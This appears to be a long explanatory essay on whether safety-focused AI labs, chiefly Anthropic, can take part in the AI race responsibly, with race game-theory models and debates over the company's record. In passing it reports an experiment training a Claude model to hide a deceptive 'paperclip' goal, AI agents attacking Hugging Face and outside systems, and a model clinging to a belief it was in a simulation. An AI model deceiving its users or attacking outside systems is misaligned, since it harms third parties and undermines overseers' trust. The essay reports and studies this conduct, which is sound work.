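# Can an AI Developer Take Part in the AI Race Responsibly? The Arguments over Safety-Focused Labs and the Race Framing

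## What the AI race is and what a virtuous developer would be

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence. A handful of companies are competing, as are the United States and China in a somewhat different sense. Several of the companies began as safety projects. Their founders believed that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, doubted that anyone could stop its development, and decided to build it themselves. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a safety-focused developer is one that gives reducing AI risk as its reason for existing. People have argued for years about whether a company can be careful and stay at the frontier. Much of the argument concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because its leaders defend trying to do both more explicitly than anyone else.

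In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him about the stakes, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson calls the company's reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. She argues that if advancing more cautiously always turns out to be the more dangerous option, nothing could make Anthropic stop.

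Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, names a stopping condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he believes that people can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This makes his position falsifiable in principle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or why Anthropic would notice if that belief were false.

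### The founding stories

The sequence starts with DeepMind, a research firm that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", and if it was coming anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes that email and a later one in which Musk worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Musk eventually sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its mission. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI's origins went back to an insult from Google's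 co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist".

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. In the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, the founders want AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The same line on OpenAI's website today does not include the word "safely".

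Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They told Vox in 2023 that they had left to build a safety-first company from the ground up. They tried to write that priority into the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection if shareholders sue them for failing to maximise profit. The founders also planned a trust whose members would hold no equity and would eventually elect three of the company's five directors.

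Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the board members who tried and failed to remove Altman, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. He chose to keep the company out of the market altogether, with no stream of products. According to the launch statement reproduced in Computing's *Ilya Sutskever forms new AI startup to pursue 'safe superintelligence'*, its business model would keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

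So each group of founders blamed the incentives of earlier companies and designed its own to avoid them. But they still needed capital. Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by mid-2023, and Vox reported a leaked pitch deck in which it sought up to $5 billion more to build models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion, much of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. By August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, observers believed that some of its investors were pressing Sutskever for a product. This is weak evidence, since Globes gives it as an estimate and Sutskever has not commented, but he set up the company to avoid this kind of pressure. Whether each new entrant also sped up the whole field is a separate dispute.

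### Two races

"The AI race" can mean a contest between companies or a contest between states, and people slide from one to the other without noticing.

The contest between companies is very close at the end of 2026. Zvi's *AI #195* listed the newest models in mid-November. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable on one composite index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. Google had a new Gemini 4 model called Neon, and the Chinese company Alibaba had Qwen4 Max. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also in the race, and all of them compete for customers, staff and investment. Anthropic was going public the same week that *AI #195* appeared.

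In the contest between states, the United States and its allies compete with China for military and political power. Governments use subsidies, supply chains and export controls on chips. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they currently hold a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay by Amodei as a plan for like-minded democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies. The American and Chinese governments also talk to each other. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes their agreement on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

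The contests overlap because companies build the models that states want. After the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry in early 2025, Amodei counted companies by country, telling ChinaTalk that three to five in the United States could make frontier or near-frontier models and that now one in China could too.

Still, a reason for the United States to stay ahead of China does not by itself give Anthropic a reason to stay ahead of OpenAI. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks could therefore erase much of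 any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI or Google. But it is less than a quarter of even a six-month lead over China, and the American lead shrinks only if the other American companies wait too.

The argument from China has more force against measures that would bind every American developer at once. Amodei uses it against such measures when he rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough that this is not a strong objection. The argument is also about what a country should do, which does not by itself settle whether a company should compete.

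### Capability work and safety work

Capability work makes AI systems able to do more, through larger training runs, better training methods, and tools that let a model act on a computer by itself. Safety work makes a system less likely to do harm, whether because someone misuses it or because it pursues aims its makers didn't intend. It also includes finding out whether the system has such aims. Most people would like more safety work relative to capability work, but the same experiment often belongs to both.

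A project that Vox watched at Anthropic in 2023 shows why. Hubinger's team was training a version of Claude to deceive. It would have a public goal known to the user, such as giving the most helpful harmless answer, and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply the industry's standard training method at the time, in which a model learns from human ratings of its answers, and see whether the deception survived. If it did, that method could not be relied on to remove deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, warned Hubinger not to assume the result, since training might destroy naive deception because it is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but said that if the deception vanished, "you don't know if you just didn't try hard enough to get deception".

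That catch makes the experiment both kinds of work. A negative result is informative only if the researchers have made the model as good at deceiving as they can, and a model that is good at deceiving is more capable in one of the ways people fear. The model also has to be strong to start with. Kaplan told Vox that work on safety was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need to run experiments on frontier models, and this is the core of Anthropic's reason for building them. But it is only a reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, which someone else could build. The standard training method in the experiment also had two uses, since it made models both more helpful to customers and better behaved.

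The founders of Safe Superintelligence promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but they didn't say how anyone would measure which was ahead. The distinction between safety and capabilities work now matters in practice. Under a rule that Amodei described in November, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, but safety work is exempt. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing part of the work of building more capable AI systems. How much the rule slows this depends on who decides whether an experiment like the paperclip one counts as safety work.

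### Three senses of "virtuous"

When people call an AI company responsible, or deny that it is, they may be talking about its motives, its conduct or its net effect on the world. In a fair amount of the quarrel over Anthropic, one side makes a claim about one of these and the other side replies with evidence about another.

Having good motives means that the people in charge really want to reduce the risk. Hubinger's post is decent evidence of that, since companies preparing a stock-market listing don't usually tell the public that their industry may kill everyone. It isn't conclusive, and Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company's warnings get it accused of hype and of seeking rules that would favour it. But sincerity may matter less than people think. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) is prepared to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine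 and still does not want him setting the pace, especially while his company is winning.

Good conduct means that the company keeps its own rules even when it loses customers, staff, capital or influence by doing so. Competitive pressure is the loss of these that a developer suffers by being more careful than its rivals. The six-week delay looks like a real instance of good conduct under that pressure. Anthropic postponed its training run and held back general release of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse, although Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Zvi considers the longer record mixed. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see. Olson counts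 it against Anthropic that the company had recently refused to give a British government agency access to its latest model for testing.

Good net effect means that the world is safer because the company exists. Amodei accepts this test. He writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that it could bring the total risk from AI below what it would be "if we didn't exist". This is by far the hardest of the three tests to check, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. We can't know whether its founders would have stayed at OpenAI and made that company more careful, or whether the same investors would have funded someone worse. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and he thinks the track record favours Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers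 Warn* (2026) collects remarks by Representative Greg Casar, who answered the November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. His objection was that delays are not enough, and he did not dispute that Anthropic had really delayed its model.

OpenAI's history shows how a company can have good motives and still fail to keep a promise. If its founders meant every word in 2015, their motives were good, but their promise to work free of financial obligations held only until it became expensive. Within a few years they had concluded that they would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and in 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit. OpenAI argued that the mission was what mattered and that no existing legal structure could both raise the money and serve the mission, which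 is at least arguable. Deciding whether its motives were good or whether it kept its promise would not settle whether the world is safer with OpenAI in it.

### Four positions

Amodei and his colleagues hold that a careful company at the frontier lowers the total risk because it can study the strongest models and draw its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top. Critics such as Olson think that every frontier developer is compromised because money and competition drive it forward whatever its founders intended. Others reject the race framing itself, which describes AI as a contest where the first to finish gains most and slowing down means losing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this objection to the rivalry between nations. Some would rather see careful people and money go to smaller research groups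 and to independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and that Amodei has proposed letting inside the companies.

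## How game models treat a careful developer in a race

Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk, as Amodei claims, depends on how its presence changes what other companies do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to study this. A theorist specifies what each developer wants and can do, then works out how each would respond to the others. The resulting numbers help show which assumptions the argument depends on, but they aren't forecasts.

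### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first true AI. Several later papers extend this model. Each team's capability c, meaning its skill at building AI, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

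A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That seldom changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10, but if they range only up to 0.5, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled by being reckless.

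The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggest that teams might reach it step by step, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. A team with no rivals would gain nothing by skimping on safety and would choose s = 1, so all the danger in this model comes from competition. This follows from the model's assumptions, since no team is careless or wrong about how safe its own system is.

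### A team that insists on full safety

Suppose one team always sets its safety level to 1. Its score is its capability minus 1, so it beats a rival with safety level s only if its capability lead exceeds 1 − s, which is also the chance that the rival's AI ends in disaster. So the careful team needs its biggest lead when losing would be worst. It needs a lead of 0.1 against a rival at s = 0.9, and 0.6 against a rival at s = 0.4. If both teams draw their capability from the same range and µ is 1, the careful team leads by more than 0.6 only 8 per cent of the time. This rises to about a quarter of the time at µ = 2, but stays below half however large µ gets.

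This holds the rival's behaviour fixed. Armstrong and colleagues don't study a team that publicly commits to full safety, but we can use their payoffs to work out how a rival who knew both capabilities would respond. If the careful team is behind, the rival can win without dropping any precautions, so it has no reason to drop them. If the careful team is ahead by 0.3, the rival can win only by setting its safety level, s, just below 0.7. That gives it an expected payoff of about 0.7, compared with 1 − e if it loses, so it cuts corners whenever enmity, e, is above 0.3. The careful team then loses, and the chance of disaster is about 30 per cent.

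By contrast, a leader with the same advantage who will cut safety as much as needed to stay ahead wins at a safety level of 0.3 in the paper's equilibrium with full enmity, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. So when the race is close, a competitor who has credibly given up cutting corners is much less dangerous than an ordinary one, even though it loses. It is still more dangerous than no competitor, since the rival alone would have chosen full safety. The result also requires the rival to believe the commitment, because a rival who suspects a bluff will act as it would in an ordinary race.

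### More teams, more enmity, more information

In the paper's simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2.

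Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas at µ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
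| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, extra teams and greater enmity between them both raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does letting teams know one another's strength. A team that knows only its own strength takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When teams know one another's strength, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens much more often. In late 2026, the leading American developers publish benchmark scores within a few points of one another, which looks uncomfortably like the second situation.

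Both findings have exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger slightly, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

### Adding luck

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models states racing for a military technology, replaces this certainty with a probability. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a lead in score improves the odds of winning. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win whatever its score. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the original one.

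A careful team does much better when luck helps decide the race. If two teams are equally capable, but one is at full safety and the other at s = 0.4, the careful team always loses under the original rule. Under the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, it wins about 35 per cent of the time when decisiveness is low (m = 1), but under 3 per cent when m = 6. Low decisiveness also generally makes everyone safer, because rivals gain little by skimping on safety.

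It also changes the finding about information. Learning a rival's capability can reveal that the two sides are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut safety sharply. The second effect dominates only when decisiveness is high. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, public information is the more dangerous kind only above m = 6 or so. The paper's historical example of harm from ignorance is the missile race of the 1950s, when the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Such cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, and the paper acknowledges that decisiveness is difficult to quantify.

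In game models where the loser's system can also cause a disaster, both sides invest less in safety than when only the winner's can, because each bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This assumption is closer to the actual AI industry, where several companies run frontier models at once. It weakens the hope that a careful company can make the world safe just by finishing first.

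### When a careful entrant lowers the total risk

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any of these papers. A lone developer works at a safety level of s = 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 0.20. (In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone team would be fully safe, so this developer must be somewhat careless or impatient for other reasons.) A second developer then enters and works at s = 1. The first developer now has a rival and drops to s = 0.4.

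If the entrant wins, there is no disaster, and if it loses, the risk of disaster is 0.60. If its chance of winning is p, the total risk is (1 − p) × 0.60, which is below the original 0.20 only if p is above two-thirds. An entrant with a 50 per cent chance of winning therefore raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.30, even if it behaves perfectly throughout.

A two-thirds win rate is hard to reach. As calculated above, a fully careful team drawn from the same pool of talent as its rival wins less than half the time under the original rule, so the entrant would have to be clearly more capable than its rival. It would also have to be as careful as it thinks it is, because at a safety level of 0.9 it needs to win more than four times in five, and at 0.8 it can't lower the risk at all.

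The threshold falls quickly if the entrant's practices spread. Suppose the first developer's customers or staff start asking it for the same tests, and its safety recovers from 0.4 to 0.6. The entrant then lowers the total risk if it wins more than half the time. If the first developer's safety recovers to 0.7, the entrant needs to win more than one time in three. At 0.8 any chance of winning is enough, and at 0.9 the entrant lowers the risk even if it never wins. So in this example the entrant's influence on its rival matters more than whether it wins. Whether real practices spread this way has to be settled by evidence rather than by a model.

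The result also depends on the starting point. If other competitors had already pushed the first developer down to 0.4, the entrant didn't cause the drop. The baseline risk is then 0.60, and any chance of a careful winner lowers it, provided that the entrant doesn't push the others down further. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic comes from people assuming different starting points.

### What makes cooperation on safety easier

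In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield ask when companies would maintain a decent level of safety on the understanding that others will too. All three were at OpenAI at the time. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on research and products, as long as none of them competes by cutting safety.

A two-by-two payoff table yields five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate by being careful. The company trusts the others to cooperate, and it expects everyone to gain a lot if all are careful and to lose badly if none are. It would also lose little by being the only careful company and gain little by being the only careless one.

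A safety-focused developer can work on some of these. It can open itself to inspection, which gives rivals grounds for trust, and it can try to persuade them that the shared loss would be severe. Persuading them matters because, as Askell and colleagues point out, a company that underrates the danger sees less downside to exploiting others' restraint, and more cautious companies know this. But joining the front of the race also makes it closer, which increases what a company gains by cheating. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to success first, which in the earlier model means acting as if enmity were zero.

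They also argue that drug companies, which gain a lot from being early to market, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, legal liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. They doubt that these forces are strong enough in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A company couldn't cover the damages from a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but concede that it may not.

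### What the models leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* models the race as a game played once. Real developers watch each other for years and can reciprocate restraint. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is. They add that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a one-off game.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing flat out is not, even though both firms care only about profit. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Good motives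 help in this model, because firms that gave some weight to the harm done to everyone else would find restraint easier to sustain.

Information also has a different effect in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that in a static race, such as the earlier model, "the issues of observability and dynamic coordination do not arise". A team that moves only once can use information about a rival only to decide how much to compromise on safety, while a firm that moves repeatedly can also use it to check that the rival is still showing restraint.

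People don't necessarily play as the theory prescribes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had paired participants choose round by round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and added to their risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which the title emphasises, was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. Both findings came from exploratory analyses. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone. Still, players seemed to respond to their opponents' choices, so a careful player may be able to influence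 the other one.

None of the race models above includes customers who can reject an unsafe product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally makes the sellers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates. This is only modestly reassuring about catastrophe, because a frontier developer is usually in the provider's position and Tsoy considers harms such as misinformation and malicious use.

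The original model leaves out learning, which is the omission that matters most for Anthropic's case. It assumes that every team already knows how to make AI safer and only has to choose how much to do, so it can't test the claim that working at the frontier teaches people how to make AI safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets safety knowledge build up over time, which makes delay valuable. In its model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing goes into capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and fitted the strength of the competition to match, so the gap between racing and coordinating deserves more attention than either figure.

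A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way, and in some versions of the model they speed up. Slowing down may hurt the lab less than companies fear, though. On Gan's fitted numbers, if one of three labs that are level falls six weeks behind, roughly the delay Anthropic announced in November, its chance of winning the commercial prize drops from 33 per cent to about 31.

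Better safety research lowers the risk in this model even when the labs don't coordinate. If the labs learn a quarter more from each month of research, the risk at an unchanged pace falls from 75 to 63 per cent. The labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which raises the risk to 66 per cent.

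## The case for a safety-focused developer at the frontier

In the worked example, the careful entrant's influence on its rival mattered more than its chance of winning. Anthropic's leaders also rely mainly on influence when they defend building frontier models. Their full argument is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, that how people build it changes the risk, that safety research needs the strongest models, and that a careful company's success changes what others do. They conclude that careful people should run a company at or near the frontier.

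### The argument in full

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi reads the end of an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. By November, Amodei held that nobody can stop or pause AI, but that companies and governments can and should slow it down. This slightly weakens the first premise, that rivals will build it anyway. If argument and example can persuade rivals to slow down, their behaviour isn't fixed, and we can infer little from the premise about when or how they will build it.

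On the second premise, Amodei argues that the risks from AI depend on what developers do. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. The main disagreement is about how much this care can achieve. Zvi thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods. If they are much harder than that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone", however well the company operates.

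The argument that safety research needs frontier models depends on what those models can do. Amodei argued in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time weren't capable of significant deception or manipulation. Studying their alignment (whether an AI system's aims match what people intend) felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine". That is a good reason for safety researchers to want strong models now, but it is in tension with Anthropic's earlier position. In 2023, Kaplan told Vox that a lack of experiments on frontier models was holding safety work back. If the models of that time could teach researchers as little as Amodei suggests, the early research case for building them was weaker than it sounded. Perhaps the best answer is that nobody can reach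 the frontier in 2026 without having built the earlier models first.

The premise about influence is the "race to the top". Amodei expects other companies to copy published safety techniques, talented people to prefer responsible employers, and detailed public accounts of the risks to improve oversight. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls taking voluntary safety measures and encouraging other companies to follow "a no-brainer". It is more cautious about regulation, because regulation can backfire and coerces people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right.

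His most concrete mechanism is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media, he says, sometimes have a similar effect. The recruitment claim is plausible because top researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them, but he names no practice or company, so outsiders can't check it. The mechanism may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research and companies need those recruits less.

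Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators inside in September 2026, soon after Anthropic did. But OpenAI had its own reason, since a swarm of its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dubach argues more generally in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because regulators were pressing all of them at once.

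In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a "successful, careful AI project" as one of several ways to reduce the risk from AI, alongside alignment research, information security, and standards backed by monitoring. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. He was ambivalent about such a project, and in mid-2022 he had been more negative because he worried that another strong company would speed up the others. After ChatGPT set off a rush, he thought one more competitor would add less to it, which implies that the case for a careful company gets stronger as the race gets worse.

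### From near the frontier to the front

These arguments don't show how close to the frontier the company has to be. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, argued that researchers need large models because some safety problems and methods appear only at scale. It also reported that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. In 2023, Anthropic could therefore present keeping its public releases slightly behind the frontier as a form of caution.

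In October 2026, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. Someone at Anthropic made a stronger claim that autumn, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei made the milder claim that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

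These versions have very different consequences. A company that can do some good from third place can lose ground when caution requires it and still be useful. If it can do no good from second place, anything that helps it win also counts as a safety measure, including a chip deal or an early release. Olson's complaint that nothing could make Anthropic stop would then be hard to answer. The October version lies between the two. It implies that a lead is worth having partly because the company can give some of it up, so the company's record of giving things up matters a great deal.

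### Calvin's nine items

The October statement was part of a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Anthropic had shown a draft federal AI bill to a few congressional offices, and somebody leaked it. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company eventually wants. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Calvin answered on 19 October that the defence still did not engage with the heart of the issue. Calvin listed nine things that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic is, and Amodei replied on 21 October.

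| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. An in-house team designing chips | Ordinary business that predates his call for pacing |
| 2. Deals for $500 billion in computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | The same |
| 5. A new responsible scaling policy without the unilateral pause commitment | Needed for flexibility |
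| 6. A weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | Needed for flexibility |
| 7. A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a misconfiguration | Could have been handled better |
| 8. The comment about second place | Could have been handled better |
| 9. The draft bill, which would override parts of state law and set a very high bar for blocking a model | Could have been handled better |

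Amodei took responsibility for the last three, but he disagreed with the list's overall point, saying that a good fraction of it follows from Anthropic's basic theory. He is right about the first four items. A company can't stay at the frontier without chips, and if its rivals use AI to do research, it will probably have to as well. Whether someone sees these items as necessary for influence or as the harm itself will depend on whether they accept the theory. The items are also substantial. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

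The concessions are more revealing, because all three admitted mistakes leaned towards Anthropic looking safer, staying ahead or facing less regulation. In its letter to Congress, Anthropic had called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". By early September, Fortune (2026) was reporting Anthropic's own finding that its Mythos 5 model had shown "motivated reasoning", holding on to its initial belief that it was in a simulation. So the company had first given lawmakers the more comfortable explanation. As Zvi reads the reply, Amodei thinks the right number of mistakes isn't zero, which is fair for a company this size. Three cases aren't many, but if a company's mistakes are honest, some of them should work against it.

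### What a costly signal has to show

Amodei answered mainly with his own list of nine things that Anthropic did for safety at a commercial cost, which he says far outweigh the items on Calvin's. Economists call such acts costly signals, meaning acts that show sincerity because an insincere actor would not accept the commercial loss.

A costly act doesn't by itself show that a company is sincere about safety. Suppose the act costs the company c and brings it b in reputation, protection from lawsuits or political favour. A company that cares only about profit will act if b is greater than c. A sincere company also puts some value, s, on the safety gain, so it will act if b + s is greater than c. The act therefore distinguishes the two only if c is between b and b + s. Amodei's list is about c. He acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each item, so b has to be estimated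 case by case. Nearly all the evidence about c is his own testimony, which doesn't include revenue figures.

The strict biology filters do well on this test. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with biological weapons. It tries to catch almost every dangerous request, so it also blocks many harmless ones. Amodei says that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise looser rules. Fear of being blamed for an attack could explain having some filters, but Anthropic's rivals face the same fear. If they really have chosen looser filters, that fear can't fully explain Anthropic's strictness. The commercial cost also recurs every day, in a field where Anthropic wants customers.

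The dispute with the US defence department in February 2026 put more at risk. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use, including one on domestic surveillance. According to Platformer, giving in would have let the Pentagon push Claude as far as it could towards systems that Anthropic's founders wanted to prevent. The administration blacklisted the company. MINT Research (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin voided the blacklist in August, finding the government's justification "slim", though a second designation is still before an appeals court. An analysis from Fudan University suggests that Anthropic uses its military red lines to build a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position. That reputation is surely worth something, but profit alone is an unlikely motive, because Anthropic would have had to bet that the reputation was worth more than the US government's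 goodwill, without knowing that a judge would help. The dispute is better evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to defend civil liberties than that it will do so to slow down.

Anthropic's positions on China are harder to interpret. Amodei supports export controls on chips, and says this has caused problems with industry partners Anthropic depends on heavily. But the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which is a large benefit. The best evidence that the stance hurts Anthropic's business more than it helps is that OpenAI has the same competitors and, according to Zvi, has stopped supporting the controls. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including through third countries, and Amodei believes it is still the only frontier developer to do so. The refusal loses Anthropic sales, but it pleases security officials and makes it harder for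 Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers, though Amodei says such copying isn't a major commercial threat. Whatever their effect on its business, both policies are about who builds AI, and are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would build it more slowly.

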